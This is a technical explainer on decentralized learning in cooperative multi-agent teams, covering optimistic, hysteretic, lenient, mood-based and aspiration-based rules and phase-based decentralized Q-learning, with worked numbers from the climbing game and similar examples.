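Averaging rewards would find agent 1's best reply if agent 2's rule stayed fixed, but agent 2 is learning too. In the climbing game, agent 1's action *a* is worth −6.33 while agent 2 explores, −30 once agent 2 settles on *b*, and 11 once it settles on *a*. Agent 1's estimate mixes rewards from all these periods, so it may not reflect how agent 2 currently plays.

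Exploration can also disrupt coordination that the agents have already achieved. Suppose both agents play *a*, agent 1 estimates *a* at 11 and *c* at 5, and $\alpha = 0.1$. If agent 2 experiments with *b*, the reward is −30 and agent 1's estimate of *a* falls to 6.9. A second experiment immediately afterwards lowers it to 3.2, and agent 1 switches to *c*. The reward is now 0, so agent 2's estimate of *a* also starts to fall, even though *a* was the right action for both agents. Matignon and colleagues call this the *alter-exploration problem*, and it gets worse in large teams. If $n$ agents each experiment with probability $e$, at least one of them does so with probability $1-(1-e)^n$. For 96 air jets and $e = 0.01$, this happens on 62% of steps.

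An obvious remedy is for agents to explore less over time, so that each eventually faces a partner whose behaviour is nearly constant. This can work with a well-chosen exploration schedule. In Matignon and colleagues' experiments, ordinary Q-learners reached an optimum in 97% of runs of the penalty game with $k=-100$, but in only 16% of runs of the climbing game. The schedule had to be found by trial and error, and changing one of its settings could turn success into failure.

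### Learning only from good news

In 2000, Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller proposed that each agent assume its teammates will eventually choose the actions that work best with its own. A low reward is then not evidence against an action, because a teammate's experiment may have caused it. The agent therefore raises its estimate of an action's value whenever a reward exceeds it, and never lowers it. With a single state and a step size of 1, the estimate is the highest reward the action has brought so far. In the climbing game, agent 1's estimates end at 11, 7 and 5, agent 2's end at 11, 7 and 6, and both agents choose *a*.

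To handle ties, a second rule has each agent keep its current choice until some other action has a strictly higher estimate. In the penalty game, suppose the team first receives a reward of 10 at (*c*, *c*). Both agents see the 10 at the same moment, so the shared reward acts as a tie-breaking signal and both adopt *c*. If they later find while exploring that (*a*, *a*) also gives 10, neither switches.

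Lauer and Riedmiller proved that this method, called distributed or optimistic Q-learning, finds an optimal joint policy if rewards and transitions are deterministic, even when the team's state changes. The agents can keep exploring at a constant rate because a teammate's exploration never lowers an estimate.

The guarantee disappears when rewards are random. A standard variant of the climbing game replaces the reward of 7 at (*b*, *b*) with 14 or 0, each with probability 1/2. The average is still 7, so (*a*, *a*) remains optimal. But the first time (*b*, *b*) gives 14, both agents record 14 for *b*, which is higher than their 11 for *a*, so they switch to *b* and receive 7 on average from then on. After five plays of (*b*, *b*), the chance that they have not seen a 14 is 1 in 32. More experience doesn't help, because the estimates can never fall. The loss can be much larger than 4 per step.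 If (*b*, *b*) gave 12 once in a thousand plays and −30 otherwise, optimistic learners would eventually choose it and keep choosing it.

### Weaker forms of optimism

Several methods try to give less weight to low rewards caused by a teammate's exploration, without overestimating actions because of lucky rewards. *Hysteretic* Q-learning, which Matignon's group introduced in 2007, uses a step size of $\alpha$ when the reward is above the estimate and a smaller step size of $\beta$ when it is below. With $\beta = \alpha$ this is ordinary Q-learning, and with $\beta = 0$ it is optimistic.

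When the steps are small, an estimate settles where the upward and downward updates balance. With $\beta = 0.1\alpha$ and a partner that plays at random in the original climbing game, agent 1's estimates settle near 6.7 for *a*, 4.8 for *b* and 4.2 for *c*, so it prefers the right action. But if both agents play *b* in the variant with the coin toss, the estimate for *b* settles near $14/1.1 = 12.7$, which is above the 11 they would get by both playing *a*. $\beta$ must be more than $0.27\alpha$ to rank the coin toss below 11, but less than $0.2\alpha$ for agent 1 to prefer *a* to *c* against a random partner. No fixed ratio of $\beta$ to $\alpha$ meets both conditions, so success also depends on how the partner's exploration changes over time. Matignon and colleagues found that hysteretic learners need exploration that declines on a schedule.

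*Lenient* learning, which Liviu Panait and colleagues proposed in 2006, reduces the agent's optimism over time. Each action has a "temperature" that falls every time the agent chooses it. While the temperature is high, the agent ignores low rewards because its partner is probably still exploring. Later it counts them, and its estimates fall to realistic averages. Leniency and exploration need separate schedules, and each affects how well the other works. Matignon and colleagues left the method out of their comparison because it was too hard to tune.

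Their own *recursive FMQ* (frequency maximum Q-value) lets the evidence set the degree of optimism. It records, for each action, the best reward so far, the average reward, and the frequency $F$ with which the best reward occurs, and it scores the action as

$$F \times \text{best} + (1-F)\times\text{average}.$$

In the variant with the coin toss, the score is $0.5 \times 14 + 0.5 \times 7 = 10.5$ if both agents keep playing *b* and 11 if both keep playing *a*, so *a* scores slightly higher. If the reward for (*a*, *a*) were 10, the agents would prefer the coin toss, although its average reward is only 7.

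The table below gives the share of 500 runs in which each method reached the optimum. The last column is for a version of the climbing game in which each joint action gives one of two rewards at random, with the same average as before.

| Method | Penalty game, $k=-100$ | Climbing game | (*b*, *b*) random | All cells random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary Q-learning | 97% | 16% | no figure | no figure |
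| optimistic | 100% | 100% | 7% | no figure |
| hysteretic | 100% | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58% |

Matignon and colleagues tuned the exploration for each method, so these figures make every method look somewhat better than it is. The evidence for hysteretic learning, lenient learning and FMQ comes only from experiments, and Yongacoglu and colleagues point out that nobody has proved that any of these methods reaches a team optimum.

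### Learning the whole table

A joint-action learner can keep a separate average reward for each joint action. Its teammates' experiments then don't confuse it, because it knows that the −30 came from (*a*, *b*) and not from *a* alone. Averaging also evens out randomness in the rewards. Once the agents know the payoff table, their only remaining problem is to choose the same optimum when there are several.

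Boutilier's solution was a convention in which the agents agree beforehand on an order of joint actions and play the optimal one that comes first, which is (*a*, *a*) in the penalty game. Wang and Sandholm, in *Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games*, explain why this may fail while the agents are learning. If each agent receives its own noisy version of the reward, their averages differ slightly and they may never see a tie. Agent 1's averages may be 10.02 for (*a*, *a*) and 9.99 for (*c*, *c*), while agent 2's are the reverse. Agent 1 then plays *a*, agent 2 plays *c*, and the team receives the penalty.

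Their algorithm, *optimal adaptive learning*, handles both problems. Each agent carries out these steps:

1. It averages the rewards of every joint action, as before.
2. It builds a simplified *virtual game* that pays 1 for every joint action whose average is within a tolerance of the highest and 0 for all others. In the penalty game, (*a*, *a*) and (*c*, *c*) pay 1.
3. It draws a random sample of its teammates' recent joint actions and plays a best reply to the sample in the virtual game.
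4. If the sample shows that the others are already playing their parts of an optimal joint action, it plays its own part of the most recent one.

The tolerance has to shrink to zero, or the agents would accept joint actions that are only nearly optimal, but it has to shrink more slowly than the errors in the averages. After $N$ samples the errors are of order $\sqrt{(\log\log N)/N}$, so a tolerance of $N^{-1/4}$ is suitable. From some point on, every optimal joint action is within the tolerance and every other one is outside it, so all the agents have the same virtual game even though their averages still differ.

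In step 4, the agents stick to the most recent optimal joint action, which prevents a subtler failure. Suppose (*a*, *a*), (*a*, *b*) and (*b*, *b*) are all optimal and (*b*, *a*) is not. At (*a*, *b*), either agent could switch alone without loss. If both break the tie at random, they play (*b*, *a*) a quarter of the time, and play never settles.

Wang and Sandholm's agents end up playing an optimal joint action with probability 1, and the result extends to teams with a changing state. The proof requires the agents' memory of past play to be at least $n+2$ times as long as the sample they draw from it, where $n$ is the number of agents. Every agent must also see every action. The table of joint-action values grows quickly with the number of agents. Seven agents with six actions each have 279,936 joint actions to evaluate per state, whereas seven independent learners need only 42 values per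 state between them.

### Keeping the best result so far

Some learning rules have proven guarantees even though no agent sees another's action. The simplest is *safe experimentation*, one of three algorithms that Jason Marden, Peyton Young, Gürdal Arslan and Jeff Shamma published in 2009. Each agent keeps a baseline action and a baseline reward. It usually plays the baseline action, but with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it tries another. If the reward is higher than the baseline reward, the action it just played and the new reward become its baseline.

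In a team with deterministic rewards, all agents see the same improvement at the same step, so their baseline actions always belong to the same joint action. The baseline reward never falls, and from any baseline there is some chance that all the agents switch to the optimum at once, so eventually they do. For small $\varepsilon$ the team then plays the optimum nearly all the time. With random rewards, the method has the same weakness as optimistic learning, because one lucky reward of 14 at (*b*, *b*) sets a baseline that (*a*, *a*) can never beat.

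The jump can also take a very long time. In the climbing game, agents at (*b*, *b*) must both experiment at the same step and both pick *a*. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ this has probability $0.05^2$, or 1 in 400. In the ten-agent game where random restarts failed, the optimum needs everyone on action 2, so a team that starts with everyone on action 1 needs ten simultaneous experiments. That happens once in ten billion steps on average, or about once in 317 years at one step per second.

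### Stochastic stability

Under other rules, agents keep making small random changes, so the team never settles permanently on one joint action. The proofs for these rules concern the share of time the team spends at each joint action.

Suppose a team moves between a good outcome and a bad one. At each step it leaves the bad outcome with probability $\varepsilon$ and the good one with probability $\varepsilon^2$. In the long run, moves in the two directions must balance, so

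$$(\text{share good})\times\varepsilon^2 = (\text{share bad})\times\varepsilon, \qquad \text{share good} = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

| $\varepsilon$ | Average stay in the bad outcome | Average stay in the good outcome | Long-run share of the good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 steps | 100 steps | 90.9% |
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 10,000 steps | 99.0% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps | 99.9% |

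An outcome is *stochastically stable* if its long-run share does not vanish as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. Here only the good outcome is stable in this sense. If $\varepsilon$ were exactly zero, the team would stay wherever it began, so the rare random moves select the good outcome. In the table, a smaller $\varepsilon$ improves the final share but slows the first escape from the bad outcome.

Random moves can favour the worse outcome. In the stag hunt, each agent earns 4 if both play A and 3 if both play B. If they differ, the one playing A earns 0 and the one playing B earns 2. Suppose each agent plays its best reply to its partner's last nine actions, with an occasional random slip. Four slips to B within nine steps make B the better reply and can move the team out of (A, A), whereas leaving (B, B) takes at least six slips to A. The team therefore leaves the better outcome more easily,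 and in the long run it is nearly always at the worse one. Young proved a general version of this result, described in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025): in games of this type, agents with long memories favour the action that is safer when the partner is unpredictable. A learning rule therefore has to be designed to make good outcomes harder to leave than bad ones.

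### Moods

Marden, Young and Pao (2011), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, designed such a rule with wind farms in mind. A turbine that takes more energy from the wind leaves less for the turbines behind it, and engineers don't know exactly how much. Each turbine can measure its own output but has no access to the others' settings.

In their rule, each agent stores a benchmark action, a benchmark reward and a "mood", which is either *content* or *discontent*. Rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

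- A content agent plays its benchmark action, except that with the tiny probability $\varepsilon^c$ it experiments. The constant $c$ is at least the number of agents.
- A discontent agent plays any of its actions at random.
- If a content agent plays its benchmark action and receives its benchmark reward, nothing changes.
- Otherwise the latest action and reward $u$ become the benchmark. The agent becomes (or stays) content with probability $\varepsilon^{1-u}$ and is discontent otherwise.

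When all the agents are content and their benchmarks are consistent, the team repeats the same joint action until an agent experiments. The experiment changes a teammate's reward, which probably makes that teammate discontent. The teammate then acts at random, which changes the others' rewards and makes them discontent too, until every agent is searching. The probability that they all then become content with a given joint action is of the order of $\varepsilon^{\sum_i (1-u_i)}$, which is largest where the total reward is highest. Since every settled joint action is about equally hard to leave, only those with the highest total reward are stochastically stable.

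This holds even if the best joint action is not an equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma where both agents earn 1/2 by cooperating and 1/3 by defecting, and a lone defector earns 2/3 while its partner earns 0, only mutual cooperation is stochastically stable. However, the proof requires the game to be *interdependent*, meaning that whatever everyone is playing, any group of agents can change the reward of someone outside it. Marden and colleagues show why this condition is needed with a game in which one agent earns 1/2 from A and 1/4 from B, whatever its partner does. That agent can settle on A without regard to its partner, and a joint action with a total reward of 3/4 is stochastically stable even though another has a total of 1.

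The result holds in the limit as $\varepsilon$ goes to 0, and a team may be very far from that limit at any practical $\varepsilon$. Adding 30 to each reward in the climbing game and dividing by 42 makes the rewards fit between 0 and 1. The optimum becomes 0.976 and (*b*, *b*) becomes 0.881. For two agents, a move from the optimum to (*b*, *b*) is then about $\varepsilon^{0.19}$ times as likely as the reverse. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the optimum is favoured by only about 2.4 to 1. Odds of 100 to 1 would need an $\varepsilon$ of about $3 \times 10^{-11}$, and with $c=2$ a content agent would then experiment about once every $10^{21}$ steps.

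In a team, a designer can stretch the reward scale, because any increasing transformation of a shared reward leaves the best joint action unchanged. Mapping 11 to 0.99 and 7 to 0.1 raises the odds at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ to about 3,600 to 1. But choosing such a mapping requires some advance knowledge of which rewards are good.

Random rewards disrupt the basic rule because a content agent reacts to any change in its reward. *Distributed Learning in the Presence of Disturbances* (2016) adapts the rule to rewards with random disturbances drawn from a finite set and proves the same result about stochastic stability.

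A faulty teammate is harder to deal with. In *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, Shah and Marden (2026) let one agent act at random while the rest follow the mood-based rule. The rewards keep changing, so no agent stays content, and in the limit the team plays every joint action equally often. In the climbing game, the average reward is then −3.44. An ordinary Q-learner with the same random partner would settle on *c* and average 1.67. Shah and Marden also prove that no rule based only on an agent's own actions and rewards can cope with every such partner in every interdependent game. The same is true of partners that always repeat one action, although their examples of this kind give the agents different rewards and so are not teams.

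A little communication may help. In *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (2026), agents send each other a single bit indicating whether they are content. The simulations used randomly drawn games, which need not meet the structural conditions that the rules without communication require. Total reward rose quickly to near its target, even when some agents had no direct link and others dropped out temporarily.

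### Aspirations

An agent can also judge its reward against an aspiration level that changes with experience. In *Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games* (Chasparis, Arapostathis and Shamma, 2011), each agent's aspiration level moves a small fraction of the way towards its latest reward after every step. An agent repeats its action if its reward is at least its aspiration. Otherwise it may switch to another action at random, and the chance of switching grows with the shortfall, up to a fixed limit. Occasionally, a small random "tremble" shifts an agent's aspiration up or down.

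The climbing game shows how this protects a good outcome. Suppose both agents have played (*a*, *a*) for a long time, so both aspirations are close to 11. A tremble lifts agent 1's aspiration to 11.5, agent 1 tries *b*, the reward drops to −30, and both agents start to search. While their aspirations stay above 7, only (*a*, *a*) can satisfy them. If they search uniformly at random, rewards average −3.44. With an adjustment of 1% per step, their aspirations take about 32 steps to fall from 11 to 7, and the agents have about a 2% chance of not playing (*a*, *a*) in that time. With an adjustment of 0.1%, they have 324 steps, and the chance of failure is less than one in 10^15.

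After a similar disturbance at (*b*, *b*), the aspirations start near 7, so both (*a*, *a*) and (*b*, *b*) can end the search, and the team often moves to (*a*, *a*). The team is therefore much less likely to leave the good outcome than the bad one, as in the chain with two outcomes. Chasparis and colleagues prove that making trembles rare enough and the adjustment slow enough brings the share of time at the best joint actions as close to 1 as desired.

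Their result covers *coordination games*, in which some set of joint actions is at least as good for every agent as all the others. From any joint action that is neither in that set nor an equilibrium, some agent can improve its own reward without lowering anyone else's. From any equilibrium outside the set, there must also be a sequence of deviations that leaves every agent with less than its current reward, so that one dissatisfied agent can start the whole team searching. The climbing game meets these conditions, and so does the stag hunt, where best replies with slips favoured the wrong outcome. In symmetric games where agents compete for a shared resource, such as a radio channel, the same rule leads them to take the favoured role equally often.

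### Why immediate rewards make this possible

Agents using safe experimentation, moods or aspirations evaluate a joint action by the single reward they receive immediately after it. If rewards are deterministic, the same joint action always gives the same reward, so an agent can compare that reward directly with a baseline or an aspiration. A drop in reward then means that some agent changed its action.

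When the state changes, the reward from one step no longer measures how good a joint policy is. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a constant reward, it takes 22 steps to accumulate 90% of the discounted total. The states the team visits depend partly on chance, so two trials of the same joint policy can give different totals. Yongacoglu and colleagues add that an agent's estimate of a joint policy's value depends on the evaluation method and on whether teammates change their policies before the evaluation ends. The agent would then be comparing its aspiration with a slow, noisy estimate, and a drop in the estimate might be due only to estimation error.

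## Learning the optimum when agents share the state but not their actions

Yongacoglu and colleagues tested their learning algorithm on a small team problem that shows why the rules for repeated one-step problems fail when actions change the state. Two agents both observe the state, which is 1 (low cost) or 2 (high cost), and each chooses action 1 or 2. If both choose the action that matches the current state, the next state is 1 with probability 0.95. Otherwise, it is 2 with probability 0.95. The discount factor is 0.8.

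In state 2, the immediate cost is 10 if both agents play 1 and 13 if both play 2. Agents that considered only the immediate cost would both play 1, but the system is likely to leave state 2 only if both play 2. Suppose for simplicity that the cost is zero when both play 1 in state 1. Starting from state 2, the expected discounted cost is then 15.6 if both always play the action with the same number as the state, and 42.9 if both always play 1.

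A short trial of each joint policy doesn't reveal this difference reliably. If both agents always play 1, the system changes state once in 20 steps on average, so it stays in its starting state throughout 63% of ten-step trials. If a teammate changes its rule halfway through a trial, the result mixes the costs of two joint policies.

Each agent has four policies, one action for each state, so there are 16 joint policies. Four of them are equilibria:

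| What both agents do | Long-run share of time in state 1 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| play the number of the state | 95% | team-optimal |
| always play 1 | 50% | equilibrium only |
| always play 2 | 50% | equilibrium only |
| play the other number | 5% | equilibrium only |

The three bad equilibria hold because both agents must play the right number to reach state 1. If either plays the wrong number, the next state is 1 with a 5% chance, whatever the other does.

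### Holding still long enough to learn

Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, address the moving-target problem by dividing time into long *exploration phases* in which all agents keep their policies fixed. Within a phase, each agent follows a table from states to actions, except that it takes a random action with a small probability $\rho$. Since the other agents' rules are fixed too, each agent faces an ordinary MDP, and Q-learning works as it does for a single controller.

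At the end of the phase, each agent uses its Q-values to list its best replies, with a small tolerance $\delta$ for estimation error. If its current policy is on the list, the agent keeps it. Otherwise it switches to a policy on the list, with inertia to prevent cycles. All agents update simultaneously, and then the next phase begins.

This learning process closely imitates best replies with inertia, provided that the agents identify their best replies correctly. The tolerance $\delta$ must therefore be smaller than the smallest difference between two unequal Q-values, and $\rho$ must be small enough that teammates' random actions don't change which replies look best. Arslan and Yüksel prove that, under these conditions, sufficiently long phases bring the team to an equilibrium and keep it at one with probability as close to 1 as desired. If the phases also grow at a suitable rate, the team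 settles on a single equilibrium with probability 1. The result covers every game in which agents can reach an equilibrium from any joint policy by switching to best replies one at a time, which includes all finite teams that share the state.

Their experiment used a prisoner's dilemma. Both agents see a record of whether they both cooperated at the previous step, and the record is right 70% of the time. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 2 and its partner loses 1. The table shows results for 1,000 policy updates from each of the 16 possible starting points.

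| Steps per phase | Share of phases at an equilibrium | Share matching exact best replies with inertia |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 13% |
| 50 | 78% | 62% |
| 100 | 93% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% | 69% |
| 50,000 | 99.8% | 97% |

Even with two states and two actions, the agents need at least 100 steps per phase to do well. In the middle column, either of two very different equilibria counts as a success. In one, both agents always defect and earn nothing. In the other, each cooperates whenever the record shows that both cooperated, and they earn 0.5 per step on average, but the procedure does not favour this better equilibrium.

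### Scoring each phase

Yongacoglu and colleagues keep the phases but let each agent notice when it has done better before. Every agent repeats the following steps.

1. **Play.** At each step of phase $k$, the agent takes the action that its policy $\pi_k$ prescribes with probability $1-\rho$, and a random action with probability $\rho$.
2. **Update.** It makes the usual Q-learning update for the action $u$ that it took in state $x$, with a step size that shrinks with the number of times it has tried $u$ in $x$ during this phase.
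3. **List best replies.** When the phase ends, it lists the policies whose action in every state has a Q-value within $\delta$ of the lowest.
4. **Score the phase.** It adds up the Q-values of its own policy's actions, one for each state:
$$S_k = \sum_x Q(x,\pi_k(x)).$$
5. **Set an aspiration level.** It takes the lowest score from the previous $W$ phases and adds a small tolerance $d$:
$$\Lambda_k = \min\{S_{k-1},\dots,S_{k-W}\} + d.$$
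6. **If satisfied** ($S_k \le \Lambda_k$), it draws a completely random policy with the small probability $\gamma$. Otherwise it follows the rule of best replies with inertia.
7. **If not satisfied** ($S_k > \Lambda_k$), it draws a random policy with a much larger probability $\kappa$. Otherwise it follows any update rule that the designer likes, such as best replies with inertia.
8. **Reset.** It returns its Q-values to a fixed range and starts the next phase.

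An agent can do all of this using only the state, its own actions and its own costs, even if it does not know that it has teammates.

The score in step 4 is not quite the cost of the joint policy. A Q-value is the cost of taking an action now and replying optimally to the teammates afterwards, so the score flatters an agent whose policy is not a best reply. The two-action game with $a=5$ and $\beta=0.9$ shows the effect:

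| Joint policy | Discounted cost | Agent 1's score | Agent 2's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,2) | −50 | −50 | −50 |
| (1,1) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| (1,2) | 60 | −39 | 51 |
| (2,1) | 60 | 51 | −39 |

At (1,2), agent 1 incurs a cost of 6 now, but its Q-value is calculated as if it will then switch to 2 and incur −5 per step, so its score is $6 - 45 = -39$. A suboptimal joint policy's score can be lower than its true cost, but it is always above the optimal score. If the agent's policy is a best reply, its score is the true cost, which is above the optimal cost. If it isn't, then in some state the policy's action costs more than the best reply, which itself can't cost less than the team optimum. The smallest gap between different scores in this game is 1, so the tolerance $d$ must be less than 1/2, or the agents might accept a joint policy that is slightly worse than the best.

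### Why the window is finite

An agent could instead compare its score with the lowest it has ever received. But scores are estimates, and one unusually lucky phase could give (1,1) a score of −60. The agent would then be dissatisfied even at the optimum, which scores −50, and would keep drawing random policies with probability $\kappa$ forever. Safe experimentation has the same weakness when rewards are random. If the agent compares only against scores from a finite window, it forgets the false score after $W$ phases.

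The window also must not be too short. Suppose the team leaves (2,2) because an agent has drawn a random policy. As long as −50 remains in their windows, the agents are dissatisfied everywhere else, so they search. If they fail to return within $W$ phases, they forget the −50, and (1,1) may become the best result they remember, in which case they would be satisfied with it. Satisfied agents therefore also need to explore, though rarely, because a team that has forgotten the optimum, or never found it, has no other way out of a bad equilibrium.

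### A bound on the time spent at the optimum

To analyse the algorithm, Yongacoglu and colleagues compare it with an idealised procedure in which the agents know whether their joint policy is optimal. Agent $i$ draws a random policy with probability $\gamma_i$ when the joint policy is optimal and with probability $\kappa_i$ when it is not. Let $|\Pi_i|$ be the number of agent $i$'s policies, and let $\mu$ be the long-run share of phases in which the team uses an optimal joint policy.

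If the team is at an optimum and nobody explores, it stays, because every agent is already playing a best reply. The probability that nobody explores is at least $1 - \sum_i \gamma_i$. If the team is not at an optimum, all the agents might explore in the same phase and draw their parts of the same optimal policy. The probability of this is at least

$$r = \prod_i \frac{\kappa_i}{|\Pi_i|}.$$

In the long run, the share $\mu$ does not change from one phase to the next, so

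$$\mu \;\ge\; \mu\Big(1-\sum_i\gamma_i\Big) + (1-\mu)\,r.$$

Rearranging gives

$$\mu \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\sum_i\gamma_i}{\sum_i\gamma_i + r}.$$

The bound approaches 1 as the $\gamma_i$ shrink while the $\kappa_i$ stay fixed. As in the rules for repeated problems, the team is much less likely to leave the good outcome than the bad ones.

### The theorem and the order of its parameters

By the main theorem, the learning agents can do almost as well as the idealised ones. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, the parameters can be chosen so that, in the long run, the joint policy is team-optimal with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The theorem covers all common interest games in which any state can be reached from any other through some sequence of joint actions, provided that $\delta$, $d$ and $\rho$ are small enough for the game.

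The designer has to choose the other parameters in order. The first is $\kappa$, which can be any probability strictly between 0 and 1. Next, $\gamma$ must be small enough relative to $\kappa$ to bring the bound close to 1. The window $W$ must then be long enough, given $\gamma$ and $\kappa$, that it almost always contains a visit to an optimal policy. The phase length $T$ comes last because the agents need accurate scores in every phase of the window, and a longer window gives them more chances to get one wrong. When the window contains an optimum and all its scores are accurate, an agent is satisfied exactly when the joint policy is optimal, as in the idealised procedure.

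The theorem shows that suitable parameters exist, but the values in its proof are impractical. For the small simulated team with $\gamma = 0.001$, the proof requires a window of more than 300 million phases, while the simulations used windows of 30 or 50.

The theorem also concerns the policies the agents adopt, not every action they take. When those policies are optimal, each agent still takes a random action with probability $\rho$ at each step. With ten agents, two actions each and $\rho = 0.05$, at least one agent departs from its policy on 22% of steps.

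The agents would not need the window if they started with a cost level that only optimal policies can meet. Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that, with such a fixed level, the team converges to an optimal joint policy with probability 1 if the phases are long enough and satisfied agents' exploration dies out fast enough. If the level were too high, the team could settle on a suboptimal policy, so the result depends on knowing roughly what the team can achieve.

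### What the simulations found

The simplest version of the algorithm in the simulations does not use best replies. Dissatisfied agents draw a random policy after every phase ($\kappa=1$), and satisfied agents keep theirs except when they explore. Phases last 5,000 steps and the window is 50 phases. With four policies per agent, $r = 1/16$. This version is simple enough to calculate the idealised procedure's share exactly as well. An exploring agent draws its old policy a quarter of the time, so the team leaves the optimum with probability $1-(1-\tfrac34\gamma)^2$ per phase.

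| $\gamma$ | Lower bound | Idealised procedure, exact | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.385 | 0.459 | 0.432 |
| 0.01 | 0.758 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| 0.005 | 0.862 | 0.893 | 0.864 |
| 0.001 | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.952 |

The measured shares are about three percentage points below the exact ones, and the last is also below the bound. The bound applies only to the idealised procedure, so this is not a contradiction. Learning agents sometimes misjudge their scores, and they lose time at the start. The short window may also contribute. A random search misses the optimum 50 times in a row about 4% of the time, after which the window no longer contains any record of it.

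The bound is much too pessimistic when dissatisfied agents use best replies. In another version, dissatisfied agents explored with probability $\gamma + 0.1$ and otherwise followed best replies with inertia, in phases of 10,000 steps. At $\gamma = 0.05$, the team was at the optimum 63.8% of the time, compared with a bound of 1.4%. At $\gamma = 0.001$, it was there 97.2% of the time, compared with a bound of 24.2%. The bound includes only cases in which both agents explore in the same phase and draw the right policy. With best replies, one agent can draw its part of the optimum and the other can then reply to it.

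### What happens with more agents

Take ten agents that each have 32 policies, for example because they have two actions in each of five states. If dissatisfied agents always draw at random, then

$$r = 32^{-10} = 2^{-50} \approx 9\times10^{-16}.$$

For the bound to reach 95%, the sum of the ten $\gamma_i$ must be at most $r/19$, so each must be about $5 \times 10^{-18}$. At that rate, an agent would almost never explore in any feasible experiment. The bound gives only a sufficient condition, and nobody has measured how small $\gamma$ needs to be in a team of this size. The simulations with best replies suggest the requirement can be much weaker.

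Search time is a more direct problem. Ten agents that draw random policies need about $10^{15}$ phases on average to find a unique optimum. At 5,000 steps per phase and the air jets' rate of 100 steps per second, that takes nearly two billion years. Best replies can shorten the search if they lead to the optimum from many joint policies, but not if every agent has to switch before any of them benefits, as in the ten-agent game where random restarts failed.

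This method is even less feasible for the air jets. To hold a cylinder still along one axis, one jet needs only about 5,000 Q-values, but the number of its possible policies has 803 digits. It would draw one of these policies at random when it explores. The theorem covers such a team but doesn't provide a practical way to train it.

### The coordination that remains

The agents exchange no messages while they learn, but the method requires them all to see the same state without error, use the same sequence of phase lengths and start at the same moment. They must therefore be given a common schedule and clock beforehand. If one agent's phase ended in the middle of another's, the second agent's score would mix results from two joint policies, and that score would stay in its window for $W$ phases.

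Choosing the tolerances also requires knowledge that the agents don't have. The limits on $\delta$ and $d$ depend on the smallest gaps between Q-values and between scores, which nobody can calculate without knowing the game. A cautious designer could choose very small tolerances, but the estimates would then need to be more accurate, which requires longer phases.

### Phases of different lengths

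*Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2023) removes the common schedule from the method that finds an equilibrium. Each agent chooses its own phase lengths, which must be between $T$ and $RT$ steps.

Their main change is to the step size. If an agent uses a step size of $1/n$ at its $n$-th visit, its estimate of an immediate cost is the average of all the costs it has observed. If a teammate changes its rule after 5,000 visits, the agent needs another 95,000 visits before the outdated costs make up only 5% of the average. With a constant step size of 0.08, the weight of the old data falls by 8% at each update, so it reaches 5% after 36 updates. However, the estimates never settle completely, so the step size has to be small and the result holds with high probability instead of certainty.

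Inertia also matters more here, because other agents may reach the ends of their phases while one agent is still learning about their current policies, and inertia gives them some chance of leaving those policies unchanged. The proof shows that, whatever the schedules, there are regularly stretches of at least $T/N$ steps in which no agent can change its policy. If $T$ is large enough, each agent can correct its estimates during such a stretch.

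The simulation used two agents in a game with two states, a constant step size of 0.08 and phases of random length between 5,000 and 15,000 steps. At the equilibria, the agents match each other's actions in the low-cost state and mismatch them in the high-cost state, which makes a return to the low-cost state likely. Four of the 16 joint policies do this, so a randomly chosen initial policy is an equilibrium about a quarter of the time. Over 500 trials, the share of trials at equilibrium rose from 26% at the start to 73% after 20,000 steps and 98% after 40,000.

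The theorem guarantees only an equilibrium. The paper suggests that constant step sizes would also let the team-optimal algorithm work without a common schedule, but it does not prove this. A proof would have to account for the blended scores, because a teammate's change shortly before the end of a phase would distort the score even with a constant step size.

### Searching only when dissatisfied

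*Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* by Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021) studies a rule under which an agent must keep its policy if it is within $\varepsilon$ of a best reply, and may otherwise switch to any policy. A *satisficing path* is a sequence of joint policies that follows this rule. The paper proves that such a path leads from every joint policy to an approximate equilibrium in all two-agent games, and in symmetric games with any number of agents, where the agents are interchangeable.

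The learning algorithm built on this result runs in synchronised phases and lets dissatisfied agents try random policies from a fine grid. It reaches an approximate equilibrium with high probability in symmetric games. Because the grid includes randomised policies, the algorithm works even when there is no equilibrium in deterministic policies, unlike methods based only on best replies.

However, this test of satisfaction is wrong for a team. At (1,1) in the two-action game, both agents are playing best replies, so neither may move under the rule. An agent with an aspiration level compares its result with what it has achieved before, so it can be dissatisfied even at an equilibrium.

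### Sharing a random seed

In a symmetric game, agents can avoid most of the search by considering only what would happen if they all took the same action. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) turns this idea into a learning rule. The name comes from the economist John Roemer's *Kantian equilibrium*, in which each agent takes the action it would want everyone to take.

Each agent keeps a Q-value for each state and action, which estimates the long-run reward if all agents take that action now and then follow the best common policy. After every step, each agent sees its own reward, the next state and a *match bit*, which indicates whether all the agents took the same action. It updates its Q-value only if they did. Every update is therefore a sample from a single-agent MDP in which choosing an action means that everyone takes it. That MDP doesn't change while the agents learn, so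 the ordinary convergence proof for Q-learning applies. The agents' Q-values all converge to the same limits, and choosing the action with the highest limiting value in each state gives the best policy among those in which all agents follow the same fixed mapping from states to actions.

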